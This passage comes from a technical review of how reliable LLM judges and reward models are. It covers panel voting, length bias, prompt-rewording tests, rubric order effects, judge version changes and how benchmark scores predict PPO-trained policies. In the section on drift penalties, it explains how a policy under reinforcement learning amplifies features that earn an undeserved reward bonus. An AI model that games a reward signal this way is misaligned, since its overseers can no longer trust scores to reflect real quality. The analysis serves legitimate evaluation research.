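The same calculation for harmless edits gives 0.007. Voting would raise S from 0.95 to 0.993 and lower R from 0.30 to 0.216. For a flaw the judge detects in 70% of runs, voting would raise R from 0.70 to 0.784. A majority vote reinforces the judge's most frequent verdict, so it helps with flaws the judge usually detects and hurts with those it usually misses.

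Panels have a similar problem if the models miss the same things. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, a task close to checking a claim against its evidence. The number of independent votes in a panel of k judges is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. For one set of questions φ was 0.391, so the nine judges provided the equivalent of 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, and no voting rule could have corrected those. The panel was never meaningfully more accurate than its best member, and on one of the three sets it was 6.5 points less accurate.

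*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) estimates that a panel of ten judges was worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that dependence was stronger among accurate frontier judges. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), juries of three models were never significantly more accurate than the best single judge, although the comparison favours the single judge because it was picked after seeing the results. These studies measured accuracy instead of R, but they give little reason to expect that a panel would notice changes that most of its members miss.

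Giving the judge more context can help much more. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that searched for the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then told the user that the passages it found didn't contain the answer, even though one of them gave a price range. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong in three separate runs, but caught the error once it could read the passages.

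On a larger collection of claims, showing three judges the source material raised their balanced accuracy from 0.565–0.587 to 0.775–0.795. Without the source, the most expensive judge did worse than the cheapest did with it, despite costing at least ten times as much. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of errors a judge flags and the share of correct items it leaves alone, so, like an average of S and R, it can hide an imbalance. But at 0.775, neither share can be below 0.55, so the improvement can't come only from flagging more or flagging less.

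### Labels that surface form can predict

The August study also examined why ordinary benchmarks hadn't revealed such low sensitivity, by training simple programs to predict the gold labels of public test sets from surface form alone. One program used only the length of each answer, another counted features such as digits, punctuation and hedging words, and a third used short sequences of characters. None of them had access to the question or could check whether an answer was correct.

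They examined five sets, four of which contain pairs of answers. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Test set | Labels predicted from surface form |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench, human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |

RM-Bench comes out best, probably because it presents right and wrong answers in the same three styles. The MT-Bench figure is high considering that Zheng and colleagues' experts agreed with one another only 81% of the time, excluding ties. Voters may have been swayed by length, or the longer answers may really have been better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* proves that comparisons alone, however many are collected, can't distinguish between these explanations. Controlled edits can help, because the researcher knows whether the substance changed.

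These percentages probably overstate how much an ordinary judge could gain from surface form. The researchers trained the programs on other items from the same test set, so the programs could learn its quirks. Short character sequences also carry some meaning. In the only two cases where a program trained on one set could be tested on another, it did much worse than on its own set.

*UNMASK* (2026), a separate analysis of RewardBench 2, shows where some of these patterns occur. In the focus domain, length and formatting were the main features that distinguished the bad answers. In the safety domain, an apologetic refusal was a perfect sign of the good answer. In the precise instruction following domain, none of the 95 candidate features tested predicted the label, though the search could have missed patterns that those features can't express.

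### How a preference for short answers can raise a score

Because reward models tend to favour long answers, Lambert and colleagues designed the original RewardBench with correct answers that were about as long as the wrong ones or shorter. This stops a judge from scoring well just by preferring long answers, but it gives an advantage to judges that prefer short ones, since the shorter answer is correct in 59.7% of pairs in the released data.

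Suppose a judge recognises the correct answer in 60% of pairs and can't tell which answer is correct in the other 40%. Suppose also that the correct answer is the shorter one equally often in both groups. The table shows the judge's accuracy in per cent, depending on what it does when it can't tell.

| When it has no idea | Correct answer is longer (40.3% of pairs) | Correct answer is shorter (59.7%) | All pairs |
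|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the longer answer | 100 | 60 | 76.1 |
| Guesses | 80 | 80 | 80.0 |
| Picks the shorter answer | 60 | 100 | 83.9 |

A fix that turned a preference for long answers into an equally strong preference for short ones would raise the score by 7.8 points, although the judge would be no better at recognising correct answers. The judge would also score 3.9 points higher than one with no length bias. The margin of error with 2,985 pairs is only about 1.4 points, so significance tests would not expose the problem, but reporting accuracy separately for the two groups of pairs would.

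*Patterning in Practice* reports a fix that overcorrected. The researchers retrained a reward model with a cruder version of their fix that used only answer length. On RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 42.0% to 72.0% on pairs where the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, but fell from 87.6% to 46.3% on pairs where the right answer did. The retrained model was marking good answers down for being elaborate. Its score on RewardBench 2 also fell, from 74.0% to 64.6%, which would have been a warning sign.

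## JudgeSense, a test of rewording the judge's instructions

A developer who edits a prompt to remove a bias also changes its wording, and wording alone can change the judge's verdicts. If a harmless rewording of the old prompt changes accuracy as much as the fix did, the developer hasn't shown that the fix works.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared two ordinary judging prompts on ten questions. In 5 of 20 cases, switching prompts changed which answer the judge preferred in most runs. But one prompt also asked for step-by-step work, so wording wasn't the only difference.

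An LLM judge can give different verdicts when the same prompt is rerun. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a widely used test of chatbots. Rerunning the default set-up changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts but moved the total score by only about one point, because most of the changes cancelled out. A version that asked for no reasoning and dropped several other instructions lowered the total by 4.09 points. A test of rewording therefore has to subtract the changes that would have happened anyway, as JudgeSense does.

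### Forty pairs of instructions

Bellibatlu (2026), in *JudgeSense*, published a first version in April 2026 and has since rebuilt the benchmark. It now has 880 items in four tasks:

| Task | Items | What the judge decides | Allowed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 250 | Whether a statement is correct | Yes or no |
| Coherence | 250 | How coherent a summary is | 1 to 5 |
| Relevance | 250 | Which of two passages better fits a medical search query | A or B |
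| Preference | 130 | Which of two chatbot answers is better | A or B |

Each task has five wordings of the same instruction, such as "How coherent is the following text?" and "Score this text's coherence". These make ten pairs per task and 40 in total. Each item goes to the judge with both wordings from one pair.

A program checks that both wordings in a pair allow the same answers, that neither reverses the meaning of yes and no, that both name the right quality, and that they aren't almost identical. No person or model checked that the wordings mean the same thing, and Bellibatlu calls their equivalence an assumption. The assumption looks safe because the wordings are short and very similar, but that similarity also means JudgeSense tests only mild rewording.

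The April version shows why the check on yes and no is needed. One of its factuality prompts asked whether a response contained errors, so "yes" meant the opposite of what it meant in the others. GPT-4o-mini approved 119 of the 125 factuality pairs as equivalent, yet most judges contradicted themselves on about 37% of the approved pairs. Correcting for the reversed prompt raised eight of the nine judges to perfect consistency. Developers who write their own rewordings need more than a language model to check them.

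### Subtracting ordinary inconsistency

The Judge Sensitivity Score (JSS) is the share of items on which the two wordings produce the same verdict:

JSS = items with the same verdict under both wordings / items judged under both wordings

Bellibatlu also repeats each prompt unchanged and subtracts the judge's agreement with itself:

ΔJSS = JSS − agreement between identical runs

Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, gave the same coherence rating 99.8% of the time when the prompt was repeated exactly, but 79.2% of the time when it was reworded. Its ΔJSS is −0.206, so rewording changed about 21 more ratings per 100 than repetition did.

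Random variation between a judge's runs can hide the effect of rewording. Suppose a judge rates a summary 4 in 70% of runs with one wording and 30% with the other, and rates it 3 in the remaining runs. Two runs with different wordings agree 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time, and two runs with the same wording agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Changing the wording moved the chance of a 4 by 40 percentage points, but ΔJSS is only −0.16. Bellibatlu therefore sets aside any result in which a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time.

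When Claude Haiku ran inside agent software instead of through a direct connection, it became less consistent across wordings on the coherence task, with a JSS of 0.560. Its agreement between identical runs fell by more, so ΔJSS moved closer to zero, to −0.124. Developers should measure a judge in the set-up they will use.

Like the invariance measure S, JSS would give a perfect score to a judge that always answered "yes".

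### Results by task

Bellibatlu tested 25 judges from eight companies, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Most of the judges are small or mid-sized, and none is from OpenAI, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest judges.

| Task | Judges with usable results | Average ΔJSS | Clearly larger than 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 19 | −0.181 | Yes |
| Factuality | 24 | −0.057 | Yes |
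| Preference | 20 | −0.045 | Narrowly missed |
| Relevance | 24 | −0.034 | No |

The last column matters because ΔJSS is negative on average whenever wording has any effect, so a result below zero proves little. Bellibatlu treats changes smaller than 0.02 as unimportant and accounts for the tendency of models from the same company to behave alike.

Coherence stands out mainly because its scale has five levels, which gives a verdict more ways to change. When Bellibatlu merged ratings of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low", the average went from −0.181 to −0.074. Most rating changes were by a single point, and some may be harmless in training. If a new wording lowered every answer's rating by one point, JSS would count every rating as changed, but the policy would still learn to prefer the same answers.

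Larger judges weren't reliably steadier. Among three sizes of Qwen3, the 14-billion-parameter model was steadier than the 32-billion one on relevance (−0.004 versus −0.036), and they were about equal on factuality.

The evidence on whether newer judges are steadier is mixed. Of the 16 judges with usable results on all four tasks, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the steadiest and Llama 4 Scout, also fairly recent, was the least steady. Gemini's coherence score may overstate its steadiness, since it agreed with itself only 90.2% of the time on that task, just above the cut-off. Bellibatlu draws no conclusion about age, because newer models also differ in size and training.

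### Do judges always choose the first answer?

The April version reported that eight of nine judges chose answer A in every preference pair and all nine did so in every relevance pair. This seems to contradict Soumik, who found position bias of at most 0.04.

The current version doesn't repeat the April result. Half of the judges now choose A in at most about 50% of preference verdicts, and the highest share for any judge on either task is 60.0%. The lowest is 4.5%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on preference, but this reflects the program's failure to parse 43% of the model's replies.

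The choice of pairs probably explains most of the April result. The April version showed each pair in only one order, so it couldn't distinguish a judge that favoured the first position from one that correctly preferred the first answer. When models from several companies give identical verdicts on every pair, the test is the most likely cause. JudgeSense now shows each pair in both orders, so a judge with no position bias should choose A about half the time.

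Soumik's pairs of identical answers made position bias hard to detect, especially because the judge could declare a tie. JudgeSense requires the judge to answer with only A or B, so it must choose one even when it rates them equal, and even a slight preference for a position can show in its choices.

Some position bias probably remains. A judge that chooses A in 60% of verdicts across both orders must have chosen A in both orders for at least a fifth of the pairs.

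### Typos, line breaks and synonyms

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) tested even smaller edits in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. Item response theory is a statistical method from exam design that estimates students' abilities and the properties of the questions together. Choi and colleagues treated each judged text as a student and each prompt version as a question, which let them separate a text's estimated quality from the effect of the wording.

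They made three edits to each prompt:

- Typos in up to five prominent words, such as "tsak" for "task".
- Three extra line breaks.
- Five synonyms, such as "assess" for "evaluate".

They then measured how much the judge's use of the rating scale varied between versions of the prompt, and accepted variation of up to 10%. They also required at least 70% of the differences in estimated quality to be real rather than estimation error.

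None of the seven judges met both standards on every criterion. GPT-4o met both on 6 of 14 criteria for judging text and on none of the 6 for judging images. The results are mixed on whether larger models are steadier on text, although Choi and colleagues conclude that they are. GPT-4o was much steadier than GPT-4o-mini at rating the fluency of summaries (6% variation against 60%), but the larger of two Qwen3 models was less steady than the smaller on three of five criteria for chatbot answers.

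More detailed definitions of the criteria often reduced the variation in ratings. When GPT-4o rated how natural a reply sounded, they cut the variation from 28% to 10%, and adding step-by-step reasoning cut it to 1%. But step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o-mini's variation from 21% to 47%.

These results may overstate the effect of trivial edits. The measure doesn't subtract differences between identical runs. Some synonyms weren't neutral either. In one prompt "sophisticated" became "complex", although complexity was one of the qualities to be rated. The prompts printed in the paper also contradict themselves. The dialogue prompt calls for a naturalness rating from 1 to 5, then specifies an answer from 1 to 3. That conflict might well make a judge's ratings inconsistent.

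### Is the scoring to blame?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the sensitivity to prompt wording reported in language models comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates. One common scoring method compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options, and another searches its reply for an exact pattern. Both can mark a correct answer wrong because of how the model expressed it.

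When Hua and colleagues scored the small model Gemma 2 by probabilities on a set of science questions, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates. When an LLM judge instead compared the model's written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5. The ranking of four models also became much more stable across templates, with the average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

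However, Hua and colleagues reworded the instructions to the models answering the questions, not those to the judge. They also gave the judge the correct answer. Their results don't show that a judge's verdicts on open-ended answers would stay the same if its own prompt changed.

Their objection fits the April version of JudgeSense, in which the reversed yes-or-no prompt created most of the apparent inconsistency on factuality. Bellibatlu has since removed that prompt and now records refusals and unreadable replies separately. Refusals don't count towards JSS, but an unreadable reply still counts as a disagreement. On relevance, the program couldn't read 32.7% of Claude Sonnet's replies with one wording and 12.2% with the other, so Bellibatlu doesn't treat that result as evidence about wording.

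The effect of wording on the other judges is unlikely to be only a scoring problem, since it appears in all four tasks. But the five-level scale accounts for over half of the largest effect, so Hua and colleagues' point still partly holds. The right fix for a developer depends on the cause. A better parser or output format can help with unreadable replies, but changed judgments call for a better judge or an average over several prompts.

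### Testing a fix with several wordings

Suppose a developer adds a warning about length bias to a judge's prompt, and accuracy rises from 70% to 74%. The developer then tries five equivalent wordings of the old prompt and gets accuracies between 67% and 73%. Since rewording alone can shift accuracy by 6 points, the 4-point gain could easily be due to the new prompt's phrasing rather than the warning.

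Comparing the new prompt's 74% with the old prompts' average of 70% doesn't solve this, because the new prompt might just have a lucky wording. The developer should add the warning to all five old prompts, varying its phrasing too, and run all ten prompts on the same pairs of answers. Here are two invented outcomes, with accuracy in per cent:

| Wording | Old prompt | With the fix, outcome 1 | Change | With the fix, outcome 2 | Change |
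|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 74 | +4 | 74 | +4 |
| 2 | 67 | 70 | +3 | 68 | +1 |
| 3 | 73 | 76 | +3 | 70 | −3 |
| 4 | 69 | 74 | +5 | 71 | +2 |
| 5 | 71 | 76 | +5 | 67 | −4 |
| Average | 70 | 74 | +4 | 70 | 0 |

The first row is the developer's original test, which is the same in both outcomes. The fix helps with every wording in outcome 1, but in outcome 2 it does nothing on average, and the original gain was luck.

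With only five wordings, the 95% margin of error on the average change is

margin = 2.78 × s/√5

where s is the standard deviation of the five changes. The 2.78 replaces the usual 1.96 because five values give only a rough estimate of s. In outcome 1, s is 1.0 and the margin is 1.2 points, so the gain is between about 2.8 and 5.2. In outcome 2, s is 3.4 and the margin is 4.2 points.

Using the same base wordings on both sides makes the test more precise because differences between those wordings cancel out. If the developer had written the five new prompts independently of the old ones, the margin in outcome 1 would have been about 3.4 points.

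This margin covers the choice of wording but not the choice of answer pairs, and extra wordings can't make up for a small or unrepresentative set of pairs. The developer should also run each prompt twice to see how many verdicts change when the wording stays the same. With 400 pairs and ten prompts, two runs take 8,000 judge calls, compared with 800 for the original test.

Developers should write all the wordings before seeing any results. In outcome 2, a developer who tried five versions of the new prompt and reported only the best would still announce a gain of 4 points over the original prompt. The same comparison should cover the target bias and the judge's resolution as well as accuracy.

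## Rubric edits and changes of judge model

JudgeSense rewords a short instruction, but developers who want to remove a bias often edit the rubric itself. Such an edit can go wrong if the judge changes its verdicts when the criteria still mean the same thing, or keeps its verdicts when their meaning has changed.

### The same rubric in a different order

*RULERS* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests three versions of each rubric: the original, one that lists the score levels in the opposite order, and a paraphrase. GPT-4o-mini used them to grade essays and summaries. The paper measures the model's agreement with human graders by quadratic weighted kappa, a form of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

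Reversing the order of the rubric's levels, without changing their descriptions, sharply reduced agreement when the judge simply read the rubric, reasoned briefly and gave a score. The drop was clearest on a set of argumentative essays.

The researchers' fix, also called RULERS, has three parts. A model first turns the rubric into a fixed checklist, and the judge marks each item 0, 1 or 2. The judge must also quote the text it is grading, and a program caps the score if too few quotes are genuine. Finally, a formula fitted to human grades rescales the scores. The order of the levels made little difference with this method. The table shows agreement with the original rubric.

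| Method | Argumentative essays | Summaries | Essays by learners of English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| RULERS | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| RULERS without the fixed checklist | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| RULERS without the quote check | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| RULERS without rescaling | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

The rescaling, which doesn't affect how the judge reads the rubric, matters most but doesn't explain the whole gain. When Hong and colleagues rescaled the direct scores the same way, using 200 human-graded essays, agreement on the argumentative essays reached 0.54, compared with 0.71 for RULERS.

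### Why order and labels matter

Choosing a score from a list resembles answering a multiple-choice question, and language models tend to favour certain positions. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) separated this position bias from a preference for particular scores. They rotated five score levels through ten orders, so that each score appeared twice in each position. A judge with no position bias would choose each position 20% of the time.

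On a set of news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. The smaller of two gpt-oss models chose the first position more often, 27.8% to 16.8%, while the larger one chose the two about equally often. No single order therefore suits every judge.

The order of the criteria can also affect scores. When a prompt asked for several scores at once, moving a criterion within the list changed its average score by up to 0.80 points on a five-point scale.

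Even the names of the scores can affect which score a judge gives. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) replaced the numbers 1 to 5 with letter grades or Roman numerals, and separately listed the levels from 5 down to 1. The table shows the percentage of scores that changed on 2,780 answers.

| Judge | Levels listed from 5 to 1 | Letter grades | Roman numerals |
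|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6 | 18.2 | 16.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2 | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31.0 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6 | 25.1 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2 | 30.5 | 33.0 |

Most of GPT-4o's changes were by a single point. The researchers didn't subtract ordinary inconsistency between runs.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, subtracted the variation that appears when a judge scores with the same rubric twice. They reversed the meaning of the numbers, so that 1 stood for "excellent" and 5 for the worst level, then converted each score back by subtracting it from 6. Gemma 4 31B gave the same score 97.7% of the time when they repeated the original rubric and 80.8% of the time when they reversed the numbers. GPT-5.4 did so 86.2% and 81.9% of the time. Reversal therefore lowered agreement by about 17 points for Gemma and 4 for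 GPT-5.4, even though the two judges had similar agreement rates under reversal.

Agreement fell in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and test set. This edit is harsher than reordering a list because people usually give high numbers to good work, and the models have presumably learned that convention.

### How a harmless edit can create a bias

A rubric edit can change the ranking of answers if it affects the scores of some kinds of answer more than others. An edit that raised every score by the same amount would leave the ranking unchanged.

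Here is an invented example. A judge always gives a short answer the 3 it deserves. It finds a longer, equally good answer harder to grade, so it gives that answer a 3 in 80% of runs and falls back on the last level in the list in the other 20%. The long answer's average score then depends on the order of the list:

- Levels listed from 1 to 5: 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.4
- Levels listed from 5 to 1: 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6

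Reordering the list has turned a preference for long answers into a bias against them. If the developer had added a warning about length in the same edit, the warning would probably get the credit for removing the old preference.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) rearranged a safety policy so that the conditions for a "safe" verdict came before those for an "unsafe" one. This shifted GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts towards "safe" (p = 0.003). DeepSeek and Gemini judges shifted the same way, but the evidence for them is much weaker (p = 0.039 and 0.049).

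Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues also ranked four answers to each prompt in two ways, first by their average scores over ten orders of the levels and then by their average scores over ten runs in the usual order. The top answer differed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the test set. Some of these differences are probably due to tie-breaking, because ten runs in one order mostly repeat the same whole number, while an average over ten orders can separate answers that had tied. The larger gpt-oss model had almost no position bias, but its top answer still changed on 21% to 38% of prompts.

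Telling the judge to ignore the order reduced position bias by only about 1%. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced it by about a third. Averaging over several random orders works better. Using three orders improved agreement with people roughly two thirds as much as using ten. Judges with little position bias gained less from averaging, or nothing.

For reversed numbers, Kim and colleagues averaged the scores from both directions. This doubles the number of judge calls, and it raised accuracy in 17 of 21 combinations on pairwise tests. Here too, part of the gain may come from fewer ties.

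### Reversing what the criteria mean

A judge that follows its rubric should change its verdict when a criterion is reversed. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* tested this on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians. Two small models, Gemma and Llama, wrote the answers. A third, Mistral-7B, reversed the meaning of the criteria, and the researchers checked the results by hand. One judge, Qwen2.5-7B, then decided whether each answer met the original criterion and whether it met the reversed one.

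| Verdicts on the two criteria | Gemma's answers | Llama's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Changed as they should | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| "Not met" both times | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| "Met" both times | 0.8% | 3.1% |

In nearly all the failures, the judge returned "not met" for both the original criterion and the reversed one. It may return "not met" by default, but some of these verdicts could be correct, because an answer can fail both a criterion and its opposite. For example, an answer that never mentions doctors meets neither "advises the user to see a doctor" nor "advises the user not to see a doctor". The hand check doesn't rule this out, because it only confirmed that the meaning had been reversed.

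A second test avoids the problem by keeping the criterion and changing the answer. Mistral wrote one answer to meet each criterion and another to violate it, which gave 493 usable pairs. The judge got both verdicts right in 37.7% of pairs and both wrong in 17.8%. It said "met" for 59% of the answers written to meet the criterion and for 40% of those written to violate it. Random guessing would get both verdicts right in 25% of pairs, so the judge did only slightly better than chance. Mistral may have failed to write some of the answers as intended, though a hand check makes this less likely.

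The study also trained a program to predict the judge's verdicts from the criterion alone, without the answer. Its balanced accuracy on held-out criteria was between 80% and 88%. This doesn't necessarily mean the verdicts are flawed, since some criteria are harder to meet than others and the program could have learned which ones.

All these results come from one small judge released in 2024, so they are weak evidence about current frontier models. Some newer judges clearly respond to changes in meaning. When *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* switched a safety policy from strict to lenient, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge, nearly always in the expected direction.

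That doesn't show the right verdicts changed. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) adjusted the gold labels to match each new definition of safety and found that most judges' accuracy dropped sharply. A judge can change some verdicts in the right direction while still applying its old idea of safety to many other answers.

Judges' verdicts can therefore change with a rubric's wording without reflecting its content. The safety judges that responded to a more lenient policy also changed 6% to 9% of their verdicts when an exception moved to a different place in the text. A developer can't tell from the number of changed verdicts whether a judge applied a rubric edit correctly. A better test measures both invariance and sensitivity to rubric edits. The developer makes one edit that keeps the meaning and one that changes it, and works out beforehand which verdicts should change.

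### Validating in the domain of use

Developers often edit a rubric to make it clearer, then check whether judges agree more. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without human labels made judges agree more with one another but not with people. The clearer rubrics may just have led them to make the same mistakes.

Agreement with people on a benchmark is better evidence, but only for the kind of material in the benchmark. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that rubric edits can preserve a judge's agreement with reference labels on a validation benchmark while lowering that agreement in another domain, by up to 27.9% for harmlessness.

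A developer therefore needs labelled examples from every domain where the judge will be used, and should report results for each domain separately, since an average can hide a loss in one of them. Validating a rubric on everyday chat does not show that it works on medical advice or refusals. The examples should also be ones that nobody used while editing the rubric.

### Keeping the rubric and replacing the judge

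Verdicts can also change when nobody touches the rubric, because a newer model has replaced the old judge. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish three kinds of change, which they call changes of origin, order and resolution. Here are invented scores for four answers:

| Answer | Old judge | Origin changes | Order changes | Resolution is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
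| A | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| C | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| D | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 |

In the first case, the new judge scores one point higher, so a developer can subtract the point. In the second, no formula based on the scores alone can reliably recover the old ranking. In the third, there is nothing left to rescale.

If the scores are used as a reward, adding one point to every score does no harm, but changing how the answers rank changes which ones are rewarded. A judge that gives every answer a 7 provides no signal.

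Zhang and Yang kept the rubric the same and compared old and new versions of three open models on short research proposals adapted from machine-learning conference submissions. Kendall's τ measures rank agreement. It is 1 if both versions rank the proposals identically and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

| Replacement | Average score | Rank agreement | Share of the top 30% that changed |
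|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 standard deviations more lenient | 0.61 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, could be chance | 0.51 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 59% |

These results contradict developers' frequent assumption that newer judges are stricter. The most serious failure, which the averages hide, is that the new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and the number of defects it listed still distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones, so the problem lay in converting its assessment into a score. Paraphrasing the prompt restored part of the spread in scores. The same model's scores on a set of code reviews did not cluster on one value.

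The new version of Gemma, by contrast, was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, and it separated sound proposals from flawed ones much better than its predecessor. A change in ranking can therefore be an improvement, but it still makes old and new scores impossible to compare.

### When to recalibrate, rescore or withhold

Zhang and Yang propose a test that takes about 200 judge calls. Both versions score a fixed set of reference items from the domain of use, including some known to be sound and some known to be flawed. The study used 48. The developer then asks three questions in order:

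1. Has the judge lost resolution? If more than half the scores are the same, or sound and flawed items differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations on average, withhold the new judge.
2. Has the order changed? If the two versions agree on the ranking less than each agrees with itself when rerun, rescore the old items with the new judge or keep the old judge.
3. Has only the origin changed? If more than 10% of items now fall on the other side of the cut-off for selection, recalibrate by fitting a formula that converts between the two scales.

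The order of the questions is sensible, since recalibrating a judge that has stopped discriminating would only hide the failure. The exact thresholds are less certain, because the researchers chose them by convention and wrote them down after seeing much of their data. They then tried the frozen rule on two more replacements, GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and a DeepSeek replacement. Under the rule, both needed recalibration. On a larger set of proposals, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 put 33% of items on opposite sides of the cut-off, and recalibration reduced this to 19%. Nobody checked on a larger set whether recalibration would help with the DeepSeek replacement.

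The second question can be hard to answer, as the Qwen result shows. On the full set of proposals, the two versions agreed on the ranking less than either agreed with itself, so by the rule the proposals should be rescored. Zhang and Yang nevertheless treat Qwen as mainly a change of origin. Recalibration corrected much of its average shift, but a formula fitted to the full set explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual scores moved, so rescoring is safer if a decision depends on individual items.

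The test also doesn't cover surface cues. In another part of the study, the researchers gave the judges a note listing defects that belonged to a different proposal. The note lowered the old Qwen's scores for sound proposals by 0.95 points and the new Qwen's by 0.30. A warning strong enough to correct the old version could therefore overcorrect the new one, so a developer who replaces a judge has to retest the bias fix.

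## From benchmark score to trained model

Every benchmark described so far tests a judge on a fixed set of answers. A developer who plans to use the judge as a reward needs to know how good the trained policy will be. Training one would show this directly, but *Preference Proxy Evaluations* (Frick, Li and colleagues) puts the cost at hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. A benchmark score is a cheap substitute, but so far it predicts the trained policy's quality only roughly.

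### PPO and the penalty for drifting

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes proximal policy optimisation (PPO) as one of the most widely used training methods. PPO makes answers more likely if they score better than expected and less likely if they score worse. A second model, trained alongside the policy, predicts the expected score. GRPO, the newer method described earlier, uses the group's average score instead. PPO also limits how much a single update can change the policy.

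Many small steps can still take the policy a long way from where it started, into answers that the reward model scores badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting:

reward = judge's score − τ × log(p/p₀)

Here p is the policy's probability of writing the answer, p₀ is the starting model's probability, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

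Suppose the policy has become ten times as likely as the starting model to write a certain answer. The natural logarithm of ten is about 2.3, so with τ at 0.05 the penalty is about 0.115. If the judge overrates that answer by half a point, the extra reward is still larger than the penalty.

If training ran until the policy could not improve any further, each answer's probability would be proportional to p₀ × e^(score/τ). The table uses this formula to show what share of answers would end up with a feature that earns an undeserved bonus and appears in 1% of the starting model's answers, assuming all answers are otherwise equal.

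| Undeserved bonus | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| 0.1 | 6.9% | 1.6% |
| 0.2 | 35.5% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 11.0% |

Real runs usually stop well before this point, but the table shows why the size of a bias matters. With the weaker penalty, a fix that halved the bonus from 0.2 to 0.1 would cut the feature's final share from 35.5% to 6.9%. Benchmarks that count changed verdicts, such as JudgeBiasBench, don't measure the size of the bonus. A stronger penalty limits the feature's growth, but it limits deserved improvements just as much, because it applies regardless of why a score rose.

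### Seventeen reward models and one starting policy

Malik and colleagues tested how well RewardBench 2 scores predict PPO results. They trained the same starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with 17 reward models, then averaged each trained policy's scores on nine standard tests. The starting policy averaged 54.1.

For comparison, Malik and colleagues used Tulu 3 8B DPO, which averaged 60.3 and was trained on the same preference data as their reward models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses labelled pairs of answers to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other, with no reward model needed during training.

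RewardBench 2 scores could be used to roughly identify the bad reward models, but above a fairly low level, a higher score made little difference to the trained policy. Reward models that scored from 49.8% to 68.5% produced policies about as good as the DPO model, and the best policy beat it. A fix that raised a reward model's score from 55% to 65% would therefore probably not change the policy's results on these tests.

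Some of the benchmark's top-scoring reward models did badly when used in PPO. They had a different lineage from the policy, meaning they came from a different starting model. The difference could be small. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT descend from the same Llama base model, yet reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct often failed to improve Tulu 3 8B SFT. Results also fell when the reward model was trained on a different kind of prompt than PPO used. Malik and colleagues tried a weaker drift penalty, but the gap remained, and other benchmarks also failed to predict it.

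They conclude that a developer should apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model instead of downloading the reward model itself. A developer who switches to a less biased reward model from another family could likewise lose more from the mismatch with their own model than they gain from the reduced bias.

The plateau has two weaknesses as evidence. The nine tests mostly measure skills such as maths and coding, so a policy could have started writing needlessly long answers or overusing headings without losing points. Malik and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint from each run, so a run that improved and then collapsed would look as good as one that kept improving.

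### Nine trained policies and 12,190 human votes

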